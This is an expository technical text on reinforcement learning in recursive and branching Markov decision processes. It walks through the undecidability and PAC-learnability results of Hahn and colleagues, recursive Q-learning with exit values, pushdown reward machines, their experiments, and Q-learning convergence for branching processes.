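Hahn and colleagues build a recursive MDP that simulates the automaton. The MDP has one component, which calls itself and has an exit for each state of the automaton.

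1. The agent picks a letter. This calls the component again and puts the letter on the stack.
2. The agent repeats this as often as it likes, then takes a special start action. The current call ends through the exit for the automaton's initial state.
3. The agent has no further choices. Each return removes the top letter and leads at random to the exit for the next automaton state, with the probabilities that the automaton has for that letter.

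The letters come off the stack in reverse order, so the agent must push b and then a for the automaton to read "ab". It must choose the whole word before the automaton makes its first random move. If it could choose each letter after seeing the automaton's state, the task would be an ordinary finite MDP, which is easy to solve.

An agent that kept adding letters would never finish. To prevent this, each choice of a letter has a small probability, say 1%, of sending the run to an "exit lane", which empties the stack and ends the run with no further reward. The agent then chooses at most 100 letters on average, and the process is proper.

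In the published argument, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the run ends in the accepting state, and the question is whether its expected reward can be at least ½. This step has a gap. A word of n letters escapes the exit lane with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is below ½ for every n above 68, so an algorithm could answer the question by checking every word of at most 68 letters.

A different reward closes the gap. Let the run pay 1 if it ends in the accepting state, −1 if it ends in any other automaton state, and 0 if it takes the exit lane. A word of n letters that the automaton accepts with probability p then earns

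0.99ⁿ · (2p − 1)

on average, which is above 0 exactly when p is above ½. Choosing between words at random cannot help, because it only averages their rewards. An algorithm that could decide whether some policy earns more than 0 would therefore solve the classical problem. Discounting multiplies each word's expected reward by another positive number and leaves its sign unchanged, so the problem stays undecidable with discounting, as Hahn and colleagues state.

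The construction also works for a pushdown reward machine in a finite environment. The agent first announces its letters, and the machine pushes them onto its stack. After the start action, the agent must repeat the letters from the top of the stack down, while the environment moves between states as the automaton would. If the agent names a wrong letter, the machine ends the run with a reward of −1, so naming a wrong letter is never better than continuing. When the stack is empty, the machine gives a reward of 1 or −1 depending on the environment's state. The construction needs the stack to record the order of the letters, so it does not show whether the same result holds for a single counter.

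### Learning the optimal value approximately

An approximate answer is much easier to get. If the optimal value is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, an estimate with an error of at most 0.01 is enough to show that the value is above the threshold. If the two are equal, no estimate with a positive error can show whether the value is above, below or at the threshold.

In the automaton example, a word of 1,000 letters that the automaton accepts with probability 0.51 earns less than a millionth. Any word longer than 458 letters earns less than 0.01, so a planner that is allowed an error of 0.01 can ignore all of them. If the best short word earns nothing, the planner can report a value of 0 and be within the allowed error, whether or not a good long word exists. An exact planner has to determine whether one exists. It can search through longer and longer words and will eventually find a good one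 if there is one, but otherwise the search never ends.

This leaves room for a positive theorem, in which Hahn and colleagues prove that the optimal value of a general recursive MDP is PAC-learnable under three assumptions:

- **Robust termination.** Every policy ends within a bounded expected number of steps, both in the true process and in every model close to it. "Close" means that the transition probabilities differ by at most ε in total and that the model adds no new transitions.
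- **Falling stack.** After k steps, the expected stack height is at most h₀ − μ(p₁ + … + p_k), where p_i is the probability that the run is still going after i steps, h₀ is at least 1, and μ is between 0 and 1 (and not 0). This also has to hold for every policy and every close model.
- **Bounded value.** The expected total reward of every policy, starting with an empty stack, lies between −b and b in all these models.

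The learner has to know ε, h₀, μ and b in advance.

Termination has to be robust to small errors because the learner plans with estimated probabilities. Suppose a component calls itself twice with probability 0.499 and returns otherwise. The expected number of calls is 1/(1 − 0.998) = 500. If the learner estimates the probability as 0.501, an error of only 0.002, the expected number of calls in its model is infinite. The falling-stack condition bounds the expected length of a run because the height cannot be negative, so the sum of the probabilities p_i is at most h₀/μ.

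The learning procedure follows from these constants. For a target error of order η, Hahn and colleagues choose a cut-off of

k = h₀b / (μη)

steps. The probabilities p_i never increase and add up to at most h₀/μ, so the chance that a run is still going at step k is at most η/b. The learner estimates the transition probabilities to within η/(k²b), unrolls the process for k steps into a finite MDP, and solves that.

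### Getting the constants from discounting

A discount factor γ provides all three constants, because discounting has the same effect on expected reward as ending the run with probability 1−γ at every step. A recursive MDP must empty its stack before it can stop, so Hahn and colleagues again use an exit lane without rewards. If no single reward exceeds R in absolute value, the total is at most b = R/(1−γ).

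For the other two constants, they add a bonus of 1/(1−γ) to the stack height for as long as the run is not on the exit lane. With γ = 0.9 the bonus is 10. On an ordinary step, the sum of height and bonus rises by at most 1 with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 the run enters the exit lane, and the sum falls by 11. The average change is at most

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 11 = −0.2.

On the exit lane, the sum falls by 1 per step. Hahn and colleagues count an empty stack as height 1, so the sum starts at 11, and they set h₀ = 1 + 1/(1−γ) = 11. They also set μ = 1−γ = 0.1, which is cautious because the sum falls by at least 0.2.

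With R = 1 and η = 0.01, the general procedure then needs 110,000 steps and transition probabilities accurate to about 8×10⁻¹⁴. A direct argument for discounted rewards does far better. Hahn and colleagues show that a total model error of ε changes the discounted value of any policy by at most

εR / (1−γ)²,

which is 100ε here. An accuracy of 0.0001 is enough for a value error of 0.01, and a cut-off at 66 steps adds at most another 0.01. The large constants therefore come mainly from the generality of the theorem, which also covers processes with no discounting at all.

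Even the direct version can be too slow to run. A two-symbol stack can have about 10²⁰ different contents within 66 steps, and Hahn and colleagues describe their evaluation of the learned model as "not necessarily efficient". In the automaton example, a planner that tried every word of up to 458 letters over a two-letter alphabet would have to check about 10¹³⁸ words. Hahn and colleagues show that an efficient planner would make the whole discounted method efficient. They also prove efficient PAC learning for recursive MDPs whose components have only one exit each, given a known bound on the expected running time.

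## Recursive Q-learning on recursive decision processes

Exact planning with a stack is undecidable in general, and approximate planning may have to search an enormous number of stack contents. Hahn and colleagues also propose a version of Q-learning for recursive MDPs that needs no planner and stores no values for whole stacks. It replaces the stack with a short list of the rewards the agent can expect after each way the current call could end. If every call can end in only one way, the method converges with a finite table, even though the stack has no height limit.

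### Components, calls and returns

A recursive MDP consists of finitely many components, which are small MDPs that can call one another like procedures in a program. Etessami and Yannakakis introduced the model in *Recursive Markov Decision Processes and Recursive Stochastic Games* to analyse programs that combine chance, choice and recursion. Each component has entries, where a run can start, and exits, where it can end. It also contains boxes, each of which represents a call to a component, possibly the one that contains it. A box has a call port for every entry of the component it calls and a return port for every exit. A component's vertices are its ordinary nodes and the ports of its boxes.

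When a run reaches a call port, the port's box goes onto the call stack and the run continues at the matching entry of the called component. When the run reaches an exit, the top box comes off the stack and the run continues at that box's return port for this exit. If the stack is empty at an exit, the run ends. The full state is a pair (κ,q) of the call stack κ and the current vertex q, so a finite description produces an infinite MDP.

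Hahn and colleagues use a cloud-computing example in which one component, H, handles interruptions. Handling an interruption costs 0.01, and with probability 0.3 another arrives in the meantime. H then calls itself twice, once for the new interruption and once to redo the old one. When the work is finished, H returns 0. The agent can instead upgrade the task's priority, which costs 0.2 and returns 1. If a call returns 1, the H that made it skips its remaining work and also returns 1, so a single upgrade clears all the waiting copies of H. The two return values are H's two exits.

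A designer can always reduce a component to one entry by making a separate copy of the component for each entry. This method does not work for exits, because they carry information back to the caller about how the call ended.

### Pushes as calls, pops as returns

Probabilistic pushdown automata and recursive Markov chains are equivalent. Brázdil, Kučera and colleagues (2013) explain the intuition by comparison with compilers, which turn recursive programs into plain programs that manipulate a stack. Converting a pushdown reward machine into a recursive MDP requires the reverse translation, from a stack to recursion. Hahn and colleagues write that recursive MDPs can capture any context-free requirement on a finite MDP. Varricchione and colleagues (2025) point out that this claim came without a formal argument, and they leave the connection to future research.

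Each stack symbol z has its own component C_z, whose vertices are pairs (s,u) of an environment state and a control state. The run is in C_z while z is on top of the stack. In each step, the agent acts in s, the environment moves to s′, and the label takes the machine to control state u′.

- If the machine leaves the stack alone, the run moves to (s′,u′) within C_z.
- If the machine pushes a symbol y on top of z, the run calls C_y and enters it at (s′,u′).
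- If the machine pops z, the run leaves C_z through the exit (s′,u′), and the caller continues from (s′,u′).

The caller pushes several symbols by making several calls in a row, starting with the symbol that belongs on top. The run swaps z for y by calling C_y and then leaving C_z from the point where C_y ended. Silent moves become vertices with one action. In the A-B-C task, three A's put the run three calls deep, and each C is a return.

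Most reward machines also need the exit lane from the undecidability proof, which adds an exit to every component. The run takes this lane when an episode ends with symbols still on the stack or when a discount factor stops the run.

*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) also lets one reward machine call another. But as Varricchione and colleagues note, no machine in these hierarchies may call itself, even indirectly, so they cannot express every task that a machine with a stack can.

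### Exit values

Let y(κ,q) be the highest expected total reward from vertex q with stack κ. The process has to be proper, so that this total is finite. For an ordinary vertex, y satisfies the undiscounted Bellman equation

y(κ,q) = max over a of [ r(q,a) + Σ p(q′|q,a) y(κ,q′) ].

Calls and returns only move the run to a new state:

- At a call port (b,en), y(κ,(b,en)) = y(κb,en).
- At an exit ex with box b on top of the stack, y(κb,ex) = y(κ,(b,ex)).
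- At an exit with an empty stack, y = 0.

These equations have infinitely many unknowns, one for every pair of stack and vertex. Hahn and colleagues observe that the stack affects the current component only through what happens after it ends. They collect this information in a vector v with one entry for each exit ex of the component. The entry v(ex), called the exit value, is the expected reward after the run leaves through ex. If two stacks give the same exit values, the agent should act the same way under both and can expect the same reward.

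The new unknowns are x(v,q), the best expected reward from q when the exits are worth v. For an ordinary vertex, the equation is the same as before, with v in place of κ. The other two cases become:

- At an exit, x(v,ex) = v(ex).
- At a call port (b,en), x(v,(b,en)) = x(v′,en), where v′(ex) = x(v,(b,ex)) for every exit ex of the called component.

The second rule calculates the new call's exit values from the caller's return ports. Hahn and colleagues prove that, in a proper process, solutions of the two systems agree at the start of a run: y(∅,q) = x(0,q), where ∅ is the empty stack and 0 is the vector of zeros. A policy optimal for the second system is also optimal for the original process.

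The component H shows what the vector has to record. Suppose n copies of H are waiting, each of which will call H once more if it receives a 0. If nobody upgrades, a call to H costs 0.025 on average, including the calls it makes itself. Returning 1 therefore saves 0.025n compared with returning 0. The agent in the current copy of H faces these choices, with returning 0 counted as worth zero:

| Waiting copies of H | Advantage of returning 1 | Upgrade now | Carry on without upgrading |
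|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.025 |
| 1 | 0.025 | −0.175 | −0.025 |
| 7 | 0.175 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.025 |

Upgrading is better when eight or more copies are waiting. The agent can determine this from the difference between the two exit values alone, without observing the stack. The quit-or-continue agent had no such number.

If every exit value changes by less than ε, the value of each vertex in the component also changes by less than ε. Stacks with nearly equal exit values can therefore share an estimate with little error, but having the same top symbols is not enough to guarantee this.

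### The three updates

Recursive Q-learning keeps a table with entries Q(s,v,a), where s is a vertex, v is a vector of exit values, and a is an action. A run starts with v = 0 and an empty stack. While acting, the learner stores the vectors of unfinished calls on the stack, but the table has no separate entries for different stacks. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, the learner makes one of three updates.

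**Ordinary step.** The update is the usual one without discounting, and v stays the same:

Q(s,v,a) ← Q(s,v,a) + α [ r + max Q(s′,v,a′) − Q(s,v,a) ].

**Entering a box.** The learner first looks up its current estimate for each return port eᵢ of the box,

v′ᵢ = max Q(eᵢ,v,a′).

It then finds the smallest of these numbers, m, and subtracts m from all of them. With the resulting vector v′, and s′ as the entry of the called component, it updates

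Q(s,v,a) ← Q(s,v,a) + α [ r + m + max Q(s′,v′,a′) − Q(s,v,a) ].

Finally, it puts v on its stack and uses v′ as its current vector.

**Leaving a box.** If the run leaves through exit k, the target is the reward plus the stored exit value:

Q(s,v,a) ← Q(s,v,a) + α [ r + v_k − Q(s,v,a) ].

The learner then takes the caller's vector back from the stack.

Subtracting m normalises the exit values. Every call in a proper process ends through exactly one exit, so adding 5 to all exit values adds 5 to the value of every action and doesn't change which one is best. After normalisation, one exit always has value 0, which leaves one fewer number to store, and calls whose exit values differ only by a constant share the same entries. In the first nested call to H, the return ports are worth −0.025 and 0, so the learner subtracts m = −0.025 and stores the vector (0, 0.025).

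### One exit per component

If each component has only one exit, v is a single number and normalisation always turns it into 0. The table then has one entry for each vertex and action, so it is finite.

The optimality equations give the same result. Every run through the component eventually leaves through its only exit and collects v there, whatever the agent does before that. Hence

x(v,q) = x(0,q) + v.

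For a call, v is the value of the box's return port (b,ex). Writing x(q) for x(0,q), the equation for a call port becomes

x(b,en) = x(en) + x(b,ex).

The value of a call is the best reward inside the component plus the best reward after it. The agent can maximise the two parts separately, so the best action at a vertex does not depend on the stack. Hahn and colleagues prove that these equations have a unique solution in a proper process, and that this solution gives an optimal policy that ignores the stack. Their result allows rewards of either sign, whereas Etessami, Wojtczak and Yannakakis (2018) had studied single-exit processes with strictly positive rewards.

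Removing the upgrade option leaves every component of the cloud task with one exit. The full task T can run as a whole at a cost of 8, or the agent can split it into three subtasks S, paying 0.5 to split it and 0.5 to combine the results. For each S, the agent chooses between two servers. The reliable one costs 1.5 and suffers an interruption with probability 0.3, in which case S calls H and receives 0.2 as compensation. The fast one costs 1 and crashes with probability 0.4, after which S starts again. With h, s and t for the values of the three components,

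h = −0.01 + 0.3 × 2h,

s = max( −1.5 + 0.3(0.2 + h), −1 + 0.4s ),

t = max( −8, −1 + 3s ).

The solution is h = −0.025, s = −1.4475 with the reliable server, and t = −5.3425. These three numbers are enough even though the number of waiting copies of H has no upper limit.

Convergence requires a proper process with finitely many vertices, learning rates that satisfy Watkins and Dayan's two conditions, and infinitely many updates of every vertex-action pair. The last condition is much weaker than the equivalent condition for a table of configurations, because a visit to a vertex counts at any stack height. But properness excludes processes whose stack can drift upwards forever.

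The contraction in Tsitsiklis's proof needs a small change. The target for a call adds two estimates, so if both are wrong by 1, the target can be wrong by 2. Let w(q) be the largest expected number of steps, including calls and returns, before the run leaves the component that contains q. Then w at a call port is 1 plus the w of the entry and the w of the return port, and at an ordinary vertex it is at least 1 plus the average w of the next vertices. If every error is at most D·w(q), applying the equations once reduces it to at most

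D·(w(q) − 1) ≤ (1 − 1/W) · D·w(q),

where W is the largest value of w. Errors measured relative to w therefore shrink by a fixed factor, without any discounting. For W = 500, the factor is 0.998.

A model-based learner can also be efficient in this case. Suppose every policy ends within an expected K steps, both in the true process and in models close to it, and no reward exceeds R in absolute value. Hahn and colleagues show that a model error of ε changes the optimal values by at most 2εK²R. With K = 100, R = 1 and a target error of 0.01, the learner needs ε = 5×10⁻⁷. It can then solve the estimated model exactly using a linear programme with one variable per vertex. The planner never unrolls the stack, so sample count and computing time both stay polynomial.

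### Why discounting adds an exit

The single-exit equation does not hold with an ordinary discount factor. Suppose the agent can leave a component either in one step with no reward, or in two steps with a reward of 1 for the first. If the rest of the run is worth V and γ = 0.9, these choices are worth 0.9V and 1 + 0.81V, so leaving in one step is better when V is above about 11.1. Because V depends on the stack, the best action does too, even though the component has only one exit. In the recursive model, this dependence appears as the exit lane, which gives the component a second exit.

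Hahn and colleagues suggest box-wise discounting, an alternative that preserves the single exit. With probability 1−λ at each step, the run leaves the current component through its normal exit, and the caller continues. In the Q-learning update, λ multiplies both terms of the target for a call. This changes the task, because an interruption now ends one call instead of the whole run. Box-wise discounting makes the process proper only if λ is small enough for that process. With λ = 0.9, a component that always tries to call itself twice still makes 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 calls on average, so the expected length of the run is infinite.

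### Several exits

With more than one exit, the best action can depend on the stack. Etessami and Yannakakis study an agent that tries to maximise its probability of ending at a chosen exit. With two exits, an optimal policy may not exist, and every policy that ignores both the stack and the history may be as bad as possible.

Hahn and colleagues prove that recursive Q-learning converges with any number of exits if the process is proper and deterministic, the learning rate is 1, and the learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often. A cycle in a deterministic process would let some policy run forever, so a proper deterministic process has no cycles. The last step of a run gets its correct value at its first update, then the step before it does, and so on back to the start.

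This theorem has little bearing on unbounded memory. If there are finitely many actions and no policy can run forever, only finitely many runs are possible from any given start. The stack therefore has a maximum height, and ordinary Q-learning on the full configurations would converge too. The benefit of recursion here is a smaller description. In an example from Hahn and colleagues, each of n components calls the previous one twice, and an equivalent ordinary MDP needs at least 2ⁿ−1 states, which is over a million for n = 20.

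For random processes with several exits, there is no convergence proof. The table is indexed partly by v, the vector of exit values, which the learner calculates from estimates in the same table. Suppose a return port has a true value of 1 and another exit has a value of 0. With α = ½, the learner's estimate for the return port might be 0.5 on one call, 0.75 on the next and 0.875 on the one after. Each estimate selects a different row. The learner may never again use the row that holds what it learned inside the component at 0.5, and the row for 0.75 still holds its initial values. With real-valued vectors and random outcomes, the learner may never return to the same row, so the condition that it updates every entry infinitely often can fail.

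In their tabular experiments, Hahn and colleagues therefore round the exit values, to the nearest 0.001 in the cloud task. Rounding makes the number of rows finite if the exit values have a limited range, but it creates another problem for a proof. Tsitsiklis's argument requires small changes in the table to cause only small changes in the targets. With rounding, a tiny change in an estimate can push v across a rounding boundary, and the target then comes from a neighbouring row that may hold very different values.

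Rounding causes little error if the table settles. It acts like adding a bonus or penalty of at most 0.0005 to each return, so the value at the start is wrong by at most 0.0005 times the largest expected number of returns. The best policy for the cloud task calls H about 2.25 times on average, so the error for that policy is about 0.001.

Knowing the correct exit values would remove most of the difficulty. All stacks with the same exit values have the same optimal Q-value for every action, which is the condition that Majeed and Hutter require for merged states. If the learner received the true vector of exit values at each call, and only finitely many vectors occurred, every row would have a fixed meaning and a fixed correct value. No one has proved that the learner can find the exit values and the Q-values together.

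### How many exits a reward machine needs

When a reward machine pops a symbol, the environment may be in any of several states, and each state needs its own exit. On the 108-cell grid with two control states, a component can have up to 216 exits plus the exit lane. Fewer exits matter, because the agent can be in only some of the cells when the machine pops the symbol.

In the A-B-C task, the machine removes a □ only when the agent steps onto the C cell in control state u₁. There is one normal exit, and the exit lane, which covers letters out of turn and discounting, is always worth 0. A single number v between 0 and 1 therefore describes the rest of the stack. With γ = 0.9, the correct values of v are 1 with no C's left, 0.9 with one, 0.73 with two and 0.59 with three. Infinitely many values are possible, but fewer than 40 remain after rounding to 0.001, because all very large counts round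 to zero. Rounding therefore caps the counter at a level that follows from the rewards. The table needs at most 1,001 rows for each vertex, including any that the learner uses only while its estimates are still wrong.

The treasure maze is similar if moves never fail. To undo a move to the right, the agent has to return to the cell where it made that move. If each entry has its own copy of the component, each copy has one exit for success and one for failure. If the agent can slip, a return move may end in other cells, and each of these cells needs an exit.

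The number of exits also explains why seeing a second stack symbol can help in DeliverWorld. With only one shopping mall, every delivery to a mall would end in the same place, but each additional mall adds an exit.

Other tasks need many exits. Hahn and colleagues describe a robot that has to reach a target without emptying its battery. Each unit of charge is a call, and each action uses one unit, which is a return. The robot can be almost anywhere when it uses a particular unit, so the 108-cell grid gives up to 108 exits, or 107 numbers after normalisation. If each number lies between 0 and 1 and the learner rounds it to the nearest 0.001, there are more than 10³²⁰ possible vectors. Only a small fraction would occur in practice, but a tabular learner cannot apply what it has learned for one vector to a similar one.

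Few reward machines therefore meet the conditions of the single-exit theorem. The agent would always have to finish a symbol in the same environment state and control state, the machine could not end an episode early, and every policy would have to terminate without a discount factor. Even in the A-B-C task, an agent can walk around the grid forever, so the process becomes proper only with a second exit.

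### Three experiments

Hahn and colleagues tested recursive Q-learning on three tasks, with ten runs per method. They compared it with ordinary Q-learning that treated calls and returns like any other transition. The ordinary learner had no access to the stack, so the experiments do not compare recursive Q-learning with tabular Q-learning over full configurations.

In the cloud task, with the upgrade option included, the tabular learner used a learning rate of 0.02, took a random action 10% of the time and trained for 50,000 steps. It quickly converged to the published optimum of −5.3425, while ordinary Q-learning kept oscillating around a worse policy. H has two exits, so no theorem guaranteed this convergence.

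Hahn and colleagues describe as optimal a policy that always uses the reliable server and never upgrades. Under the costs in their own program, however, upgrading is better once eight copies of H are waiting. A call to H from a subtask reaches that point only about once in 1,500 times, and upgrading then saves 0.025. The true optimum is therefore higher by about 0.000015, so the published figure is still correct to four decimal places. The experiment could hardly detect such a difference, so it shows that the learner works with a second exit but not that it can learn when to use that exit.

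The second task is an infinitely deep cave with two alternating types of level. The agent has fallen in without climbing equipment, which is available at a known place in one type of level. Traps on the way there move the agent to a random position and, with probability 0.5, drop it to the next level. Each step gives a reward of −1. With the equipment, the agent can climb out of a level only from the place where it fell in, so each level has a single exit. A 1% chance per step of going up a level with the equipment acts as a box-wise discount factor of 0.99.

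The best strategy crosses the traps, even though the agent may fall any number of levels. Recursive Q-learning found this strategy within 200,000 steps, while ordinary Q-learning did not improve. This result is the clearest evidence for the method, because the theorem applies to single-exit processes and the optimal policy needs no information about the stack. Ordinary Q-learning could have represented the same policy, but its estimate for each vertex mixed visits from different depths, and the cost of the remaining climb depends on depth. The recursive update separates the cost of leaving the current level from the cost of the levels above it.

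The third task is the only one with a context-free reward machine. On a 3×3 grid, the agent has to reach the centre with a sequence of moves that forms a palindrome of even length. Moves into a wall count towards the sequence but don't change the agent's position. For example, an agent in the top middle cell can go north, south, south, north, which takes it into the wall, to the centre, to the bottom and back to the centre. A pushdown automaton checks the sequence, and the agent uses a special action to mark the middle and the end. Success earns 50, a move that breaks the palindrome earns −5, and every other step earns −1. To make the process proper, the environment replaces the agent's action with the special action 1% of the time.

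The learner here was a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units, whose input included the exit values. It used a replay buffer, which stores past steps for reuse in training, and an older copy of the network for computing targets, both standard in deep Q-learning. Each stored step also included the exit values that the network had predicted at the time. The buffer held 20,000 steps, so some of these predictions were out of date when the network trained on them. The recursive learner still converged to an optimal strategy within 300,000 steps, while a deep Q-network without exit values failed to find a good one.

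A network is the more plausible choice for reward machines with many exits because it generalizes across similar vectors of exit values. But the palindrome task hardly tests large stacks. The shortest solutions take four moves from the middle of a side and eight from a corner, so the automaton never needs to store more than four symbols. A finite reward machine could handle palindromes of that length, but the experiment did not compare against one.

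## Q-learning on branching decision processes

With one exit per component, recursive Q-learning needs only a finite table, but its convergence theorem also requires every policy to end in finite expected time. A year earlier, the same six researchers had proved a convergence theorem without that requirement for a closely related model. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Branching Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2021) replaces the call stack with a population of independent entities. Its theorem requires every action to have a positive cost but allows some policies to run forever.

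### The value of a population

A branching MDP has finitely many entity types and finitely many actions. Applying action a to an entity of type q incurs a cost c(q,a) and replaces the entity with a random list of new ones, whose distribution depends only on q and a. The list can be empty, and it can contain another entity of type q, in which case the old one has in effect survived. The agent tries to minimise the expected total cost until no entities are left.

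The state of this process is the number of entities of each type. These numbers have no upper limit, so there are infinitely many states. Even with ten types and at most 100 entities in total, there are about 47 trillion states.

The agent doesn't need a table entry for each population, because the optimal cost of a population is the sum of its members' optimal costs:

V*(q₁, q₂, …, q_n) = V*(q₁) + V*(q₂) + … + V*(q_n).

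The agent can achieve this sum by treating each entity as if it were alone. It cannot do better, because the entities develop independently and watching one of them reveals nothing useful about another. One entry per type and action is therefore enough, or 40 entries for ten types and four actions. The entries satisfy

Q*(q,a) = c(q,a) + Σ p(w|q,a) [ V*(q₁) + … + V*(q_k) ],

where the first sum runs over all possible lists w = q₁…q_k of new entities, and V*(q) is the smallest entry Q*(q,a′) for type q.

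A call in a single-exit recursive MDP is like an entity in a branching decision process that splits into two, one for the called component and one for what follows the return. *Reachability for Branching Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2018) notes that the two models are equivalent when the goal depends on the probability that the population dies out or the recursion ends. If all probabilities are known and rewards are positive, linear programming finds the exact optimal total reward in polynomial time, according to *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Branching Markov Decision Processes* (2012).

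The values of a population's members add up because the objective is a total. In *Greatest Fixed Points of Probabilistic Min/Max Polynomial Equations*, Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis (2015) instead study the probability that a population ever contains an entity of a certain type. The probabilities of avoiding that type multiply across the members, so the equations contain products rather than sums.

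A similar choice between using a part or the whole as the state arises in branch and bound, a method that solves an optimisation problem by splitting it into smaller ones. *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* (2025) reports that earlier researchers used the current subproblem as the state. One transition then produces two states, so they had to derive their own Bellman updates and convergence theorems. The 2025 paper uses the entire search tree as the state, which gives an ordinary MDP. This works because the tree, unlike a branching population, has a bounded number of nodes.

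### Interruptions in the cloud

Hahn and colleagues (2021) use an earlier version of the cloud-computing example, with different costs, measured in hours. As in the later version, running T as a whole takes 8 hours, and splitting it into three subtasks S adds 1 hour, but the reliable server needs 1.6 hours for each S. The unreliable server takes 1 hour per attempt and crashes with probability 0.4, so it needs 1/0.6, or about 1.667, hours on average. The reliable server is therefore better, and splitting T takes 1 + 3 × 1.6 = 5.8 hours in total.

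Now suppose a task H of higher priority interrupts the reliable server with probability 0.3. Each H adds 0.1 hours, and with probability 0.3 it leaves two further H's behind. Its expected time x satisfies

x = 0.3 · 2x + 0.1,

which gives x = 0.25. The reliable server's expected time rises by 0.3 × 0.25 to 1.675 hours, so the unreliable one is now slightly better and T takes 6 hours.

If p is the probability of an interruption for both S and H, the equation for H becomes x = 2px + 0.1, with solution 0.1/(1−2p) for p below ½:

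| Interrupt probability p | Expected time for H | S on the reliable server | Better server | Best time for T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.6 | reliable | 5.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.167 | 1.633 | reliable | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.675 | unreliable | 6 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.8 | unreliable | 6 |
| 0.49 | 5 | 4.05 | unreliable | 6 |
| 0.5 | infinite | infinite | unreliable | 6 |

At p = ½, each H produces one new H on average. The population still dies out with probability 1, but the expected total number of H's before extinction is infinite.

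### Why the learned costs converge

After applying action a to an entity of type q, the learner sees the cost c and the new entities q₁, …, q_k. It then updates

Q(q,a) ← Q(q,a) + α [ c + min Q(q₁,a′) + … + min Q(q_k,a′) − Q(q,a) ].

For example, suppose the entry for H starts at zero and α = ½. If the first H ends without an interruption, the entry becomes 0.05. If two more H's interrupt the next H, the target is 0.1 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 and the entry rises to 0.125.

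The discounted convergence proof does not apply here. Let F again be the Bellman operator, here the right-hand side of the equation for Q* with the current table in place of Q*. There is no discount factor, and F can increase errors. For example, if all entries for S are too high by 1, the target for splitting T is too high by 3. The learner also cannot bound the costs in advance, as it could with R/(1−γ) in the discounted case, because the cost of H can be arbitrarily large when p is close to ½.

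In other undiscounted problems, proving that the table stays bounded is enough to prove convergence. The main result of *Stochastic Shortest Path Games and Q-Learning* (2014) is that the table stays bounded in two-player games. Convergence then follows from an older theorem, which requires that F never increases the largest difference between two tables. The example with T violates this requirement.

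Hahn and colleagues (2021) use two other properties of F. It is monotone, meaning that raising entries of the table can never lower a target. It also moves scaled copies of the optimal table towards the optimum. Multiplying Q* by a number λ ≥ 0 multiplies the future costs by λ but leaves the immediate cost c unchanged, so

F(λQ*) = λQ* − (λ−1)c.

When the table entries equal λQ*, the average target is lower than λQ* if λ is above 1 and higher if λ is below 1. For example, if the entry for H is 1.25, five times the correct cost of 0.25, the average target is 0.1 + 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.85, which is only 3.4 times the correct cost. If the entry is zero, the average target is 0.1, or 40% of the correct cost.

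If all the optimal costs are finite, any table without negative entries lies between 0·Q* and λQ* for a large enough λ. Because F is monotone, the average targets lie between F(0·Q*) and F(λQ*), which are closer to Q* than 0·Q* and λQ* are. Repeating the argument shows that the expected values approach Q*. Hahn and colleagues then show that the table itself converges with probability 1.

The same two properties give a rate for the squeeze. Let θ be the smallest ratio c(q,a)/Q*(q,a) in the table. If every entry is within a fraction e of its correct value, every average target is within a fraction (1−θ)e of its correct value. In the cloud example with p = 0.3, the smallest ratio belongs to splitting T, which takes 1 hour itself out of an expected total of 6. Each full round therefore multiplies the largest relative error by at most 5/6, and 13 rounds reduce it to less than a tenth of its initial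 value. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* similarly recovers a contraction for the probability of reaching a goal, with weights based on expected hitting times.

### Positive costs and random updates

The squeeze depends on θ being positive, so every action needs a positive cost. Suppose a type has two actions: one costs nothing and leaves an entity of the same type, while the other costs 1 and leaves nothing. Choosing the free action forever has a total cost of 0, so the correct value for that action is 0. But if both entries start at 5, the entry for the second action falls to 1, and the entry for the free action then converges to 1 instead of 0.

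The assumption that costs are positive can replace the assumption that every policy ends. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) describes the same alternatives for a class of ordinary undiscounted problems. If every stationary policy is proper, F is a contraction in a suitable norm. If some policies are not proper but no reward is positive, convergence is proved separately.

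The theorem of Hahn and colleagues (2021) also assumes that the learner picks each entry to update at random, independently of the past, and that every entry has a positive chance of being picked. The learning rates satisfy Watkins and Dayan's conditions. A simulator that can create an entity of any type on request meets the assumption about random choice. An ordinary run does not, because the learner can update the entry for H only after an interruption produces an H.

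This assumption seems stronger than necessary. If every type has a finite optimal cost, F contracts towards Q* when errors are measured relative to Q*. Tsitsiklis's theorem covers such a contraction and allows the noise to grow with the table, as it does here. Under this theorem, it is enough for the learner to update every entry infinitely often, in any order that does not depend on future outcomes.

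Ordinary runs with restarts can usually do this. A run may never end if exploration makes the population grow, but the learner can abandon it at any time without distorting its estimates, because each update needs only one entity and its immediate offspring. Unlike a rising counter, a growing population does not take the learner into unfamiliar parts of the table, because every H uses the same entry.

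### Infinite costs

Hahn and colleagues also prove that if a type's optimal cost is infinite, its entries grow without limit. Applying F n times to a table of zeros gives the lowest expected cost of the first n generations. For H with p = ½, each application adds 0.1, so this cost grows without limit.

Divergence can help the agent choose the right server. At p = ½, the learned running time for the reliable server keeps rising, so the agent settles on the unreliable one and learns the correct value of 6 hours for T. Recursive Q-learning has no guarantee here, because a policy that uses the reliable server has an infinite expected running time.

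However, a learner can't tell from a finite run whether a cost is infinite or just large. After 20 rounds, the value for H is 2 with p = 0.5, where the true cost is infinite, and 1.66 with p = 0.49, where the true cost is 5.

### Eleven benchmarks and a constant learning rate

Hahn and colleagues (2021) tested an implementation on eleven benchmarks. The results show that the method can work in practice, but not all of its estimates were accurate. On the "protein" benchmark, the learner's estimate was 5.067, while the correct value is 6, an error of about 16%.

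These experiments used a constant learning rate of 0.1, which the theorem does not cover and which prevents the noise from dying out. For H with p = 0.3, the learned cost has the correct long-run average of 0.25, but its standard deviation is about 0.087. If the agent always used the unreliable server, the entry for that choice would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 hours. The two servers differ by only 0.008 hours, so the learner's estimate of which is better would keep changing.

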